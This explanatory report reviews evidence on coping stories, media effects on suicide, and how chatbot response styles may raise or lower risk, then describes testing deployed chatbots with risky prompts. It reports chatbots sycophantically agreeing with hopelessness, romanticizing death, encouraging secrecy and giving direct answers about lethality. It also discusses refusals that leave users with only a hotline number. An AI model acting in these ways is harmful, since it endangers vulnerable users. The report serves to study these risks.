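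The reasons-for-living questionnaire has 23 items, each rated from 1 to 6. Among people with recent suicidal thoughts, the standard deviation of the average rating is about 1.1. A difference of 0.22 standard deviations is therefore about a quarter of a point, equivalent to each person moving five or six answers by one point.

A small drop in the average score can matter more among the people with the highest scores. If 10% of a group score above a level that signals serious concern, and everyone's score falls by 0.22 standard deviations, 6.7% would remain above it. The share would be 9.3% or 4.7% at the two ends of the confidence interval. These figures assume that people with the most severe thoughts respond as much as everyone else, which the trials are too small to establish.

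### Who tells the story, and to whom

*Effects of suicide awareness materials on individuals with recent suicidal ideation* (Niederkrotenthaler and Till, 2019) reports an online trial with 266 adults who had thought about or attempted suicide in the past year. One group read an article in which a woman describes how she called a crisis line and worked through her crisis with a counselor. Another read an interview in which an expert tells an equivalent story about a patient. The control group read about a campaign to rebuild a railway track. All three articles included a box with the crisis line's details.

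A week later, people who had read the woman's own account scored 0.71 points lower for suicide risk than the control group on the six-point scale (95% interval 0.14 to 1.27). The expert's version had no significant effect. Risk in the control group rose briefly after reading, perhaps because people in distress had hoped for something more relevant to them. Niederkrotenthaler and Till could not rule out that the box with the crisis line's details contributed to the rise.

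The size of the benefit is uncertain because 140 of the 266 participants did not answer the final survey. The 0.71 figure comes from a statistical model that also uses the earlier answers of people who dropped out. A simple comparison of those who did answer, reported in the 2022 meta-analysis, gives a gap of 0.42 points, which could be due to chance.

The effect seemed strongest in people who had attempted suicide in the past year. But the meta-analysis had one-week data on only 21 such people from this trial's story and control groups, and six of them had read the woman's account. The result is encouraging about safety, but the sample is too small to measure a benefit.

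However, *Effect of Educative Suicide Prevention News Articles Featuring Experts* (2018), a trial with 545 adults from the general population, found no significant difference between interviews in which a suicide expert did or did not mention having had suicidal thoughts. Participants' own suicidal thoughts fell by 0.25 standard deviations with the disclosure and by 0.16 without it. If personal experience turns out to be essential, a chatbot could only pass on other people's stories, since it has none of its own.

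Arendt, Till and colleagues (2025) found the largest effect in a trial of Instagram posts, reported in *Social media influencers and the Papageno effect*. They showed 180 adults ten posts by a fictitious influencer who had survived a suicide attempt and now offered hope and advice, and showed another 174 adults ten posts about the Boy Scouts. Average suicidal thoughts on a six-point scale fell from 2.03 to 1.33 in the first group and from 1.89 to 1.86 in the second. The difference is nearly 0.7 standard deviations, about three times the pooled estimate.

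It would be surprising if ten short posts really worked so much better than an article or a documentary. Participants answered the same questions just before and just after seeing the posts, so many could probably guess what the researchers hoped to find. They also became more willing to seek help from every source on the list, from parents to religious leaders, although the posts never explicitly told them to seek help. This could mean they simply answered everything more positively. Arendt and colleagues recruited partly through one researcher's social network and analyzed only the 354 people who finished the survey, out of 1,025 who opened its first page.

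### Other recent research

Trials with young people have had mixed results. Harness, Gardner and colleagues (2025) summarize two from Austria in *A “Papageno” Story Interview Suicide Prevention Intervention for Young Adults*. In one, teenagers aged 14 to 19 had fewer suicidal thoughts after watching a video in which a 17-year-old describes finding help. The other tested "It Gets Better" videos, in which LGBTQ people talk about overcoming difficulties, and found a small reduction in suicidal thoughts only among transgender and nonbinary viewers. Across all viewers, it found no effect on suicidal thoughts but more willingness to seek help, according to the review *Digital health interventions for suicide prevention among LGBTQ*.

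Harness and colleagues also filmed five American coping stories and collected 16 responses from young adults with recent suicidal thoughts. Most liked the videos, but several thought 20 to 35 minutes was too long. One said they would not watch a 33-minute interview at their lowest points. The study had no control group, and the team plans a randomized trial.

Less is known about how coping stories affect people who self-harm. Ferrar, Winstone and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Lived Experience Stories on Self-Harm*, point out that online material about self-harm can unintentionally reinforce it, and that there is little evidence that lived experience stories lead readers to seek help.

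Media guidelines already recommend coping stories, according to *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (2026), but newspapers may not print them. One young man who read coping stories written for *Young adult perspectives on media content related to suicide in South India* (2026) said he had never seen a newspaper report on someone overcoming suicidal thoughts.

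### A song about calling for help

By 2022, four studies had compared stories about suicidal thoughts with later suicide deaths. Three, including the Austrian newspaper study, found fewer deaths after such stories, and one found no link, according to Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues. Hawley and colleagues (2023) later found that fewer suicides followed certain kinds of media narrative in Toronto.

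The most direct evidence on deaths concerns "1-800-273-8255," a 2017 song by the American rapper Logic. Its title was the number of the national crisis line before 988 replaced it. In the song a man in crisis calls the line, and in the video the call is a turning point toward recovery. Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Logic’s hip hop song “1-800-273-8255”*, analyzed daily US data from 2010 to 2018 as an interrupted time series. They used Twitter posts to identify the periods when the song received the most attention: the 3 days after its release, the 28 days after Logic performed it at the MTV Video Music Awards and the 3 days after the Grammy Awards.

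| Over the 34 days | Difference from expected | Percentage change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the crisis line | 9,915 more | +6.9% (+4.6% to +9.2%) |
| Suicide deaths | 245 fewer | −5.5% (−10.1% to −0.8%) |

The rise in calls is well supported. It was significant after each of the three events and largest after the MTV performance, which also drew the longest attention. The evidence for a fall in suicides is much weaker, because the fall was significant only for the three events combined, not for any one of them. The researchers had planned to combine the events, which makes the result more credible. But attention also peaked briefly when the video came out and when the news reported the rise in calls, and suicides were slightly above expected both times. When the researchers included those eight days in an additional analysis, the overall fall was no longer significant.

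Most of the 34 days fall in a single stretch from August 28 to September 24, 2017, so anything else that lowered suicides that month would look like an effect of the song. The researchers adjusted for several other events, including celebrity suicides and National Suicide Prevention Week. Without those adjustments, the estimate drops from 245 fewer deaths to about 212.

The extra calls probably cannot explain a fall of that size, because they would have had to prevent one death for every 40 calls. The US has about one suicide a year for every 45 adults who attempt it, so the extra callers would have had to be at extremely high risk, and nearly all the calls that could save a life would have had to succeed. Either the song also helped people who never called, for example by encouraging them to talk to their families, or the true reduction was smaller. At the cautious end of the interval, 36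 fewer deaths, the ratio is one death prevented for every 275 extra calls.

The data do not show whether the callers had heard the song. The Suicide Prevention Resource Center's summary, *Association of the Song “1-800-273-8255” with Lifeline Calls and Suicides*, calls the study well designed but notes that it does not establish causality.

### Why the benefit cannot be subtracted from the harm

The benefit of coping stories can't yet be combined with the 13% rise in suicides after celebrity deaths to give a net effect, because the 0.22 is a change in questionnaire scores and the 13% is a change in deaths. To convert one into the other, researchers would need to know how much a person's risk of dying falls when their score improves, and for how long, which nobody has measured for coping stories.

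The studies of celebrity suicides count deaths but cannot fully exclude other causes. The trials can, because they assign people at random, but they are far too small to show an effect on deaths. A trial would need about 2,800 suicides to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction. Even if every participant were an adult with serious thoughts of suicide, of whom about one in 290 dies by suicide in a year, researchers would have to follow more than 800,000 people for a year.

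The amount of exposure differs too. A celebrity's suicide can dominate the news for weeks, while most participants in the trials saw one article or video once. Repeated coping stories might do more good than a single one, or people might stop paying attention to them.

Only the studies of deaths measure the benefit of coping stories and the harm of suicide stories in the same unit. Suicides were 5.5% below the expected number during the 34 days when Logic's song got the most attention, and they rise by about 13% in the month or so after a celebrity's suicide. This suggests that a very popular coping story might prevent a little under half as many deaths as a celebrity's suicide adds. However, the estimate of benefit comes from one song and could be close to zero, while the estimate of harm comes from 14 studies.

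## Response styles that could raise or lower risk

Publicized suicides can raise suicide rates, and coping stories can slightly ease suicidal thoughts. A chatbot's answers might work through the same mechanisms, or through others that a printed story lacks. The evidence on response styles comes from media studies, clinical practice, experiments on everyday advice and surveys of chatbot users. It is mostly indirect because trials of mental-health chatbots tend to exclude people at high risk (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026, *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*).

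### From a story to a conversation

A news story about a suicide reports a death, but in most chatbot conversations about suicide, no one has died. The user usually raises the subject, and the exchange may go on for months. Unlike a newspaper, the AI can also ask a question and adjust its response if the reply is worrying.

Most people who read about a celebrity's suicide are not considering suicide, while people who confide suicidal thoughts to a chatbot are already at much higher risk. A chatbot's response style reaches fewer people than a front-page story, but the same proportional change in risk would make a larger difference to the number of deaths per thousand people reached.

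*Identification* requires someone to identify with, and an ordinary conversation with an assistant includes nobody who has died, which is a good reason to expect less imitation than after a celebrity's suicide. But the user may mention a celebrity or a friend who died, or the chatbot may be playing a character. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026), an analysis of long chatbot dialogues, argues that users come to see the chatbot as an intelligent and reliable character. A character that speaks of death with longing could then influence a user much as an admired celebrity might, although this is conjecture.

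*Normalization* is plausible mainly because someone can return to the subject every night, and a chatbot that always treats suicide as a reasonable option could make it seem like one. *Position paper on symbiotic intelligence in healthcare* (Krumsvik, Høydal and Høydal, 2026) cites a meta-analysis suggesting that viewing or posting content about suicide on social media may reinforce a person's risk, though people already at risk may also seek out such content. However, general reporting on suicide has no detectable effect on suicide rates, and asking people about suicide does not seem to give them the idea. A chatbot can probably treat suicidal thoughts as common and open to discussion without causing harm, as long as it does not treat suicide itself as acceptable.

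*Method awareness* carries over most directly, because a chatbot can supply the same kind of information as a news story. A chatbot can also answer follow-up questions, and so remove doubts or practical obstacles that were keeping someone from acting, even if they already had a method in mind and could have looked it up elsewhere. This mechanism is the easiest to prevent, since a chatbot can discuss suicide at length without giving any such information.

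### Safe-messaging rules in a dialogue

Safe-messaging guidelines tell journalists to leave out explicit details of the method, avoid glamorizing the person who died and point readers to help. *The Tool for Evaluating Media Portrayals of Suicide (TEMPOS)* (Sorensen, Lien and colleagues, 2022) turns the US guidelines into ten criteria for articles, each scored 0, 1 or 2. The middle score lets raters distinguish a passing mention of a method from a graphic description, which a yes-or-no checklist would treat alike. A similar scale for chatbots could distinguish a reply that acknowledges a method the user has named from one that adds information about it.

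Pairs of raters scored 220 articles and agreed on 81% of the ratings. They agreed more on concrete criteria such as method details than on glamorization, which takes more judgment. Raters of chatbot replies would probably also find glamorization harder to judge than method details.

An average score for a conversation could be misleading, because forty careful replies do not make up for one dangerous one. A chatbot needs rules for what to ask, how to disagree with a user's view of themselves and what to do when someone turns down help, and the media guidelines don't cover any of these.

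### The interpersonal theory of suicide

The *interpersonal theory of suicide* helps predict how some of these choices might affect risk. According to the theory, people come to want to die when they feel that they are a burden on others (*perceived burdensomeness*) and that they do not belong (*thwarted belongingness*). A potentially lethal attempt, it says, also requires an *acquired capability*, a lower fear of death and higher tolerance of pain that can build up through earlier experiences.

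The two feelings may not matter equally. *Childhood trauma and suicidal behavior risk* measured both and found that only the feeling of being a burden was independently associated with the risk of suicidal behavior. The study was cross-sectional, so it cannot show that this feeling causes the risk. If it does, a chatbot that affirms a user's belief that others would be better off without them could do more harm than one that offers no company.

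The theory's implications for companionship are disputed. *Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing About Human-Chatbot Interaction* suggests that a chatbot could be an alternative source of belonging for people who lack one. In the Tampa Bay Times' *GenAI can contribute to suicidal desires*, professors who train therapists argue that a chatbot cannot provide the give-and-take of a real relationship, and that chatbot use and withdrawal from people may reinforce each other. Both may be right, because a chatbot's company could help someone with nobody to talk to but leave someone who would otherwise have called a friend worse off.

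Many people turn to chatbots because they fear being a burden. Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed 202 US adults who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. About half had thought about suicide in the past year. When asked why they turned to AI instead of a person, 62% said they did not want to burden or worry anyone, 40% said they had nobody they trusted to talk to, and 31% said they could not afford professional help.

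People who confide in a chatbot because they fear being a burden can avoid a conversation they dread, but they also never find out whether their fear was justified. Varadarajan and colleagues cite experiments in which people underestimated how willing others were to help them. Those experiments did not involve suicidal crises, so a user's fear of being a burden may sometimes be accurate. Still, a chatbot could help users test that fear rather than avoid the conversation.

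### Giving method information and romanticizing death

No ethical trial could give method information to some people in crisis and withhold it from others, so the best evidence that it is dangerous is the 30% rise in deaths by a method after the media report that a celebrity used it. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who works in suicide prevention and has had suicidal thoughts herself, says chatbots should never advise on methods (interviewed in Frances, 2025, *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*). The user loses little from this, because a chatbot can decline to give the information and still continue the conversation.

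Romanticizing death means presenting it as beautiful, or as a reunion or homecoming. Such language may make death more attractive and less frightening. In the terms of the interpersonal theory, it could strengthen both the desire to die and the capability to act on it.

The evidence that romanticizing death raises suicide risk is very weak. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) compiles reported cases, including one in which a chatbot romanticized a reunion after death. Such reports can show that the style occurs, but not how much it added to a person's other difficulties. Studies of media coverage of celebrity suicides do not isolate the effect either, because the tone of the coverage tends to vary with the celebrity's fame. The main reason to avoid the style is that it has no apparent benefit.

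### Agreeing that things are hopeless

*Sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user, becomes dangerous when the user believes that nothing will improve. *Position* (2026) explains that training can reward models for affirming what users say, so they fail to separate reassurance from endorsement. A chatbot can acknowledge that someone is in great pain without agreeing that the pain will never end.

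Chatbots do not always make this distinction. In Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025), the clinical social worker Stacey Freedenthal asked ChatGPT how it might answer someone who felt worthless, unlovable and a burden, and its sample reply partly confirmed the person's view. That is a single hypothetical example, but *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found many instances in real conversations where chatbots facilitated suicidal or violent thoughts. Chatbots also often discouraged such actions or acknowledged the thoughts, which can be helpful.

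Agreement can also build up over a conversation. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) tested AI therapists on simulated patients and examined the conversations in which a patient deteriorated severely. The main driver was *co-rumination*, the repeated discussion of bad feelings without looking for solutions. In one conversation, the chatbot adopted a patient's bleak metaphor about life and kept extending it. Because the patients were simulated, the study doesn't show how a real person would react.

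In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, sycophancy correlated more strongly with bad outcomes than any other chatbot behavior (0.39, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one). However, people in greater distress may receive more sycophantic replies or remember them better. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* reports that 13% of adolescents in a large US survey said a chatbot had encouraged suicidal thoughts, but this figure also relies on their own accounts.

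An experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) provides evidence against a general harm from sycophancy. People made more accurate choices on average after consulting an AI, even though it was measurably sycophantic. The benefit came from AI advice as a whole, and making the model more sycophantic weakened its tendency to bring people's choices closer together. The paper acknowledges that sycophancy could do more harm where a person's identity is involved. A belief that one's life is worthless seems closer to that case than to a question with a correct answer.

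### Encouraging secrecy and displacing human contact

A chatbot might encourage secrecy by telling a user not to confide in family, or more subtly by presenting itself as the only one who understands. This could keep anyone nearby from noticing the danger, and it would leave the user believing that other people would not want to help.

The evidence that secrecy harms chatbot users is mostly theoretical. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people whose chatbots more often promised confidentiality also relied on them more, but the correlation was only 0.28. Causation could run in either direction, since people who already depend on a chatbot may be more likely to ask it to promise confidentiality.

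Better evidence exists on whether agreeable chatbots make human contact less appealing. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People who used the sycophantic AI were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

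A separate experiment by the same team may be more relevant to a crisis. After one conversation with a sycophantic AI, people expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them, and were more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough. Both differences were small, at 0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations, and the participants were not in a suicidal crisis. If someone in a suicidal crisis reacted the same way, they might feel less need to tell anyone who could stay with them.

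Sycophancy may also affect how people handle conflict. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic AI became less willing to repair it. Its replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. Ibrahim and colleagues tested 1,099 people for a related effect and found no increase in blame or loss of perspective-taking after one conversation. So it is unclear whether agreeable replies usually turn people against those close to them.

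Users may still prefer this style. When 500 people tried all three kinds of AI, 55% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. A company that relied on user ratings could therefore favor a style that slightly weakens users' other relationships. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) warns that making a chatbot more empathetic might reduce openly harmful replies but make users more emotionally dependent.

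### Asking directly about suicide

Research gives little support to the common fear that asking about suicide could plant the idea. Blades, Stritzke and colleagues (2018), in *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide*, combined 18 studies in which participants answered questions about suicide or saw material about it. Their suicidal thoughts fell afterwards by 0.13 standard deviations, and nearly twice as much in adolescents as in adults. The odds of suicidal behavior were 29% lower.

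Before-and-after comparisons can exaggerate the benefit of asking about suicide, because people who join a study at a bad time often improve anyway. Comparing people who were asked with people who were not is a stricter test. *What's the harm in asking?* combined eight studies of this kind and found no significant effect on distress, self-injury or suicidal thoughts and behavior. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality*, a meta-analysis of 13 studies, also found no significant harm. The evidence that asking is safe is therefore stronger than the evidence that asking helps by itself.

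Repeated questions about suicide also appear safe for most people. According to the National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts*, repeated screening had no harmful effect on children aged 8 to 12, with or without previous suicidal thoughts. *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts* found no harm on average from intensive monitoring, although a few participants reacted negatively. A chatbot should therefore notice when someone finds the questions upsetting.

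Asking also helps show what support a person needs, because someone whose thoughts come and go needs different help from someone who intends to act tonight. QPR (question, persuade, refer), a common training program, teaches laypeople to ask about suicide, persuade the person to accept help and connect them to it. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) reports a suggestion that chatbots could play this role. In most of the research, though, researchers or clinicians asked the questions, and they may be better able than a chatbot to act on a worrying answer.

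### Making a safety plan and suggesting distance from means

A *safety plan* is a short personal list of what to do when suicidal thoughts get stronger. *The experiences of consumers, clinicians and support persons* describes the usual six parts:

- the person's own warning signs
- things they can do alone to cope
- people and social activities that offer distraction
- trusted family or friends to ask for help
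- mental health services to contact
- ways to remove or limit access to lethal means

The plan is useful because someone in a crisis may struggle to think of alternatives. In six studies with 3,536 adults at risk of suicide, those who made such a plan were 43% less likely to attempt suicide or die by it than those who received usual care (95% interval 20% to 59%). On average, 16 people had to make a plan to prevent suicidal behavior in one of them. Suicidal thoughts did not fall significantly in the three studies that measured them, so a plan may help people get through a crisis without changing how often they think about suicide.

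Four of the six studies had a high risk of bias, and two did not assign people at random. A published critique, *Safety planning-type interventions for suicide prevention*, calls the positive conclusion too optimistic. It notes that some of the studies did not clearly define suicidal behavior and that there were signs of publication bias.

The results are less encouraging for young people. *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents* (Albaum, Irwin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed five studies of safety planning used on its own and found no reduction in suicidal thoughts, attempts or return visits to hospital. *Longitudinal trajectories of non-suicidal self-injury, suicidal ideation, and suicide attempts* linked adolescents' safety plans to less self-injury, depending on how their parents viewed the plan, but found no effect on suicidal thoughts. A plan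 may work better for adolescents if an adult takes part.

*Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations* reports that safety planning generally works better with follow-up calls or other continuing care. A chatbot could write a plan at any hour and return to it the next day. But in the adult studies, clinicians worked with patients in person, and part of the benefit may have come from that relationship.

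Putting distance between a person and lethal means could also lower risk by itself. In her interview with Frances, Whiteside calls reducing access to a person's preferred method one of the most effective strategies in suicide prevention. Many suicidal crises are brief, so a delay may be enough for the strongest urge to pass.

To help keep a suicidal person away from means, a chatbot may need to ask whether they have something at hand that they might use, then suggest that someone else keep it for a while. The chatbot can only suggest this, and it does not know whether the person follows the suggestion. This style involves talking about means, but it fits the safe-messaging rules because the chatbot does not need to compare methods or add details.

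### Involving a named person

A chatbot can ask who could be with the user tonight, which is more specific than advising them to seek support. A friend who responds kindly could counter both feelings in the interpersonal theory by giving the user company and evidence that they are not a burden. The chatbot can also help draft a short message, ask whether the friend is likely to be available, and suggest someone else if not.

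Varadarajan and colleagues found some support for this approach. People whose chatbots more often suggested turning to a friend, relative or peer were more likely to report contacting a trusted person afterwards (odds ratio 2.00, 95% interval 1.34 to 3.49; a ratio of 1 means no association). Suggestions of professional or crisis support had no detectable association with such contact (0.91, 0.59 to 1.39).

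This difference does not prove that naming a friend works, because a chatbot may suggest friends more often to users who mention having them. Also, 89% of the participants had received suggestions of professional or crisis support, which left few participants to compare them with.

Friends and relatives are not always safe to involve. Someone may be in crisis because of violence at home, or may have good reason to think a relative would react badly. Varadarajan and colleagues therefore recommend helping the user identify a person they consider safe, without promising how that person will respond.

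### Telling a coping story the AI did not live

Stories about coping with a suicidal crisis may work best when survivors tell them. A chatbot has never been through such a crisis, so it would deceive the user by telling one of these stories as its own. A user who found hope in the story and then learned it was invented might also doubt the rest of the chatbot's advice.

Honesty also matters to users. When Varadarajan and colleagues asked people to rate seven qualities of an AI's emotional support, honesty about its limits scored highest, at 4.46 out of 5, and warmth scored lowest, at 3.99. Both scores are high, so people seem to want a chatbot that is warm and honest about its limits.

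In *Suicidal Ideation in Online Spaces*, Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) analyzed 59,607 posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts. Users' replies to the highest-risk posts contained more personal disclosure and deeper empathy. AI replies that the researchers generated matched the content of posts more closely but were less varied, and experts often found that they lacked personal context and emotional depth.

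A chatbot can still pass on a real person's story. Whiteside recommends real accounts of people who survived suicidal thoughts and learned ways to cope, and she runs a nonprofit, Now Matters Now, that publishes them. A chatbot could offer a story that the survivor had agreed to share, say whose it is, and link to the original text or video. Quoting or linking is better than retelling, because the model might invent details or lose the survivor's voice, which may be what makes the story effective.

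Someone should check each story in advance for method details and anything that makes a suicide attempt seem like a solution. The chatbot should also ask whether the user wants to hear a story, since a person who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts may feel that the chatbot is changing the subject. In an emergency, getting the person help matters more than telling a story.

A chatbot can also tell fictional stories honestly if it labels them as fiction. Logic's song about calling a crisis line was a dramatized story. But the trials in the main analysis of coping stories do not show whether a story that users know an AI made up would have the same effect.

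### Refusing and giving a hotline number

Some chatbots may refuse to discuss suicide and only give the number of a crisis line, rather than giving the number and continuing to talk. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users with suicidal thoughts to crisis services, but a chatbot can follow that rule without ending the conversation.

The argument for refusal is that it is reliable. A chatbot that gives only a fixed message cannot provide information about suicide methods or gradually come to agree that life is hopeless, and the message directs the user to a trained person who can assess the danger. The psychiatrist Allen Frances, quoted in Speaking of Suicide, argues that people with suicidal thoughts should not use chatbots at all, because validation could lead them to act on their impulses.

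Refusing to talk about suicide may leave the person with nobody. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that cutting off a conversation could itself be harmful if it abandons someone in crisis. Freedenthal argues that treating suicide as a forbidden subject encourages secrecy and can make people feel rejected. One reader of her article turned to Google's Gemini after losing the support of a wife and then of other family. Gemini offered only a hotline number, which seemed to the reader to exist to absolve other people of guilt.

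The interpersonal theory would predict this reaction in people who already feel unwanted. Whiteside reports that suicidal people share instructions online for making a chatbot act as a therapist and never refer them to outside help. Some users evidently dislike referrals enough to try to prevent them. These accounts do not show how common the reaction is or how many people stop writing after a refusal.

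Fear of what happens next can also keep people from calling, and a phone number alone does not address that fear. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 21% said they turned to AI partly because they were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One participant worried that nobody would look after their husband, who had Alzheimer's disease, if they were hospitalized.

In the same survey, participants ranked six possible answers to an explicit disclosure of suicidal thoughts. Their favorite was to acknowledge the person and then show standard crisis resources, so the survey does not show that people at risk reject hotline numbers. They were divided on connecting the user to a human immediately, which 22% ranked first and 25% ranked last.

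Varadarajan and colleagues also measured how strongly people preferred resources or a handoff over answers that continued the conversation. They subtracted the average rank of the three resource or handoff answers from the average rank of the three conversational answers, so a positive score means people preferred resources or a handoff.

| Participants | Preference score |
|---|---|
| No suicidal thoughts in the past year | +1.30 |
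| Any suicidal thoughts in the past year | +0.54 |
| Two or more markers of risk | +0.07 |

People at higher risk were less keen on resources and handoffs, but even those with several markers of risk were about evenly balanced, not opposed. Participants ranked answers to a hypothetical message, and someone in an actual crisis might respond differently.

Repeating a crisis line number may do little for a person who has already turned it down. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested 17 chatbots with a simulated user who refused outside help. Only 2% of the replies that urged the user to seek help included a question about what was stopping them. Chatbots that stopped suggesting outside help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's support. Nepal and colleagues suggest borrowing from QPR training, which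 teaches helpers to understand and work through a person's reasons for refusing.

The evidence favors giving a crisis line number early and continuing to talk, if the chatbot can do so safely. If a chatbot often agrees with hopelessness or gives out information about suicide methods, refusing to talk about suicide may still be better.

### One disclosure answered in three styles

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she has been thinking about ending her life and that her family would be better off without her. Earlier in the conversation, she mentioned a sister she is close to.

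In an *agreeing* style, the chatbot expresses sympathy and agrees with her that she has become a burden. It promises to keep the conversation private and to be there whenever she needs it. She may feel calmer that night because someone seems to understand. But the chatbot has confirmed a belief that the interpersonal theory treats as one source of the desire to die, and her sister still doesn't know how she feels.

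In a *refusing* style, the chatbot expresses concern, says it can't discuss suicide and gives the number of a crisis line. If the user calls, she reaches a trained counselor, which may be the best outcome available. If she is afraid to call, the chatbot repeats the number and she closes the app. The chatbot hasn't directly reinforced her belief that she is too much trouble, but she may take the refusal as another sign of it.

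In a *connecting* style, the chatbot acknowledges her pain without accepting her conclusion about her family. It gives her the crisis line and asks whether she intends to act tonight and whether she has the means at hand. If the danger is not immediate, it helps her put distance between herself and those means, make a brief plan and write to her sister. If she does not want to call the crisis line, it asks what worries her about calling.

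The connecting style has the best support from the indirect evidence, but it requires the most skill. The chatbot must judge her answers correctly, avoid exhausting her with questions and have another option if her sister does not reply. If she is about to act, it should set aside the longer plan and focus on getting a person to her quickly, by contacting emergency services, a crisis line or someone nearby. The connecting style would then resemble the refusing style, except that the chatbot would keep talking with her until help arrived.

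### Expected effects and quality of evidence

The directions in the table are for suicide risk, compared with an otherwise similar answer that lacks the style.

| Response style | Expected direction | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Giving method information | Raises risk | Moderate, from deaths after media reports; indirect for conversations |
| Agreeing that things are hopeless | Raises risk | Weak, from surveys, simulations and experiments on everyday advice |
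| Romanticizing death | Raises risk | Very weak, from reported cases and expert opinion |
| Encouraging secrecy | Raises risk | Very weak, from theory and survey correlations |
| Displacing human contact | Raises risk for people with others to turn to; unclear for isolated people | Weak, from small changes in attitudes among people not chosen for suicide risk |
| Asking directly about suicide | Little change or slightly lower risk | Good on safety, weak on benefit; mostly from questions by researchers and clinicians |
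| Telling a coping story | Slightly lowers risk | Moderate for brief changes in thoughts, weak for deaths; indirect for stories an AI passes on |
| Making a safety plan | Lowers risk in adults; unclear in young people | Moderate for plans made with clinicians; indirect for chatbots |
| Suggesting distance from means | Lowers risk if the person does it | Expert support for reducing access; indirect for a chatbot's suggestion |
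| Involving a named person | Lowers risk if that person is safe and responds | Weak, from survey correlations and use in safety plans |
| Refusing with a hotline number | Depends on whether the user calls and what the chatbot would otherwise say | Weak in both directions |

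## Testing how a deployed model talks about suicide

A tester can find out which response styles a chatbot uses by writing to it as a user would and grading the answers, without involving anyone at risk. A thorough test has six steps:

1. Clinicians grade each prompt by how much harm a full answer could do.
2. The tester sends every prompt many times, because a chatbot's answers vary by chance.
3. The tester uses the same product as the public.
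4. Some conversations run for many messages, and in some the user turns down help.
5. A grader, usually another AI model, scores the answers against written criteria, and clinicians check a sample of its grades.
6. The tester weights the results by how often each kind of conversation occurs in real use.

The main published tests each leave out at least one of these steps.

Repeating a test matters because dangerous answers may be rare. A chatbot that gives none in 100 tries could still give one up to 3% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tries without a failure. Even at 1 in 1,000, if 1.2 million people each asked one risky question a week, about 1,200 would get a dangerous answer each week.

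### Five chatbots, tested in two ways

*Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) reports a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama by a team led by the research organization RAND. The team used 30 questions that 13 mental health clinicians had graded from very low to very high risk. Some were about statistics or how to help a friend, and others were about how lethal particular methods are.

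The researchers sent each question to each chatbot 100 times through its public website, called the app here, and 100 times through the *application programming interface* (API), which software developers use to build a model into their own products. This produced 30,000 answers. An AI classifier then labeled whether each answer was a *direct response*, meaning one that gives the requested information or guidance instead of refusing or redirecting the user.

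The table shows the share of direct responses to the riskier questions. The rates for individual models come from adding up the study's counts for each question.

| Model | Very high risk: app | Very high risk: API | High risk: app | High risk: API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.3) | 5.8% | 0.2% | 40.6% | 61.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 48.2% | 60.6% | 95.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 14.3% | 15.8% | 85.2% | 64.8% |
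| Grok-4.1 Fast | 2.7% | 43.0% | 17.6% | 98.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.2% | 16.7% | 37.8% | 80.0% |
| All five | 4.6% | 24.8% | 48.4% | 80.1% |

The apps were much more restrictive overall than the APIs. However, ChatGPT answered very-high-risk questions directly more often in its app than through the API, and Gemini did the same for high-risk questions.

The averages also depend on very few questions. Only six were graded very high risk, and one of those six accounts for 125 of the 138 direct responses in the apps. The three that explicitly asked for help in carrying out an attempt got 3 direct responses in 3,000 tries across the apps and the API. Repeating a question a hundred times gives a fairly precise estimate of how a chatbot responds to that wording, but little information about how it would respond to a different one.

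### Why a direct response may not be harmful

A direct response can be what the user needs. In one question, a user reported having suicidal thoughts and asked for advice. An answer that gave a crisis line and urged the person to call counted as direct, while one that declined to help and linked to a website did not. Grok's app gave no direct response to this question in 100 tries, although the model gave one every time through the API. A chatbot that refused every question would have a direct-response rate of zero and be useless to someone in crisis.

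The high-risk group also includes a question from a person who feels out of options and asks whether suicide can be justified. A compassionate answer that argued for hope could count as direct. Cantor and colleagues did not rate how harmful each answer was. They consider direct responses a concern mainly for questions about lethality, where 23.9% of app answers and 47.7% of API answers were direct.

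Among direct responses to high-risk and very-high-risk questions, 73.9% in the apps and 64.4% through the API also mentioned a crisis resource or a mental health professional. A referral does not make method information safe, so a better test would score the two separately.

### What the app adds to the model

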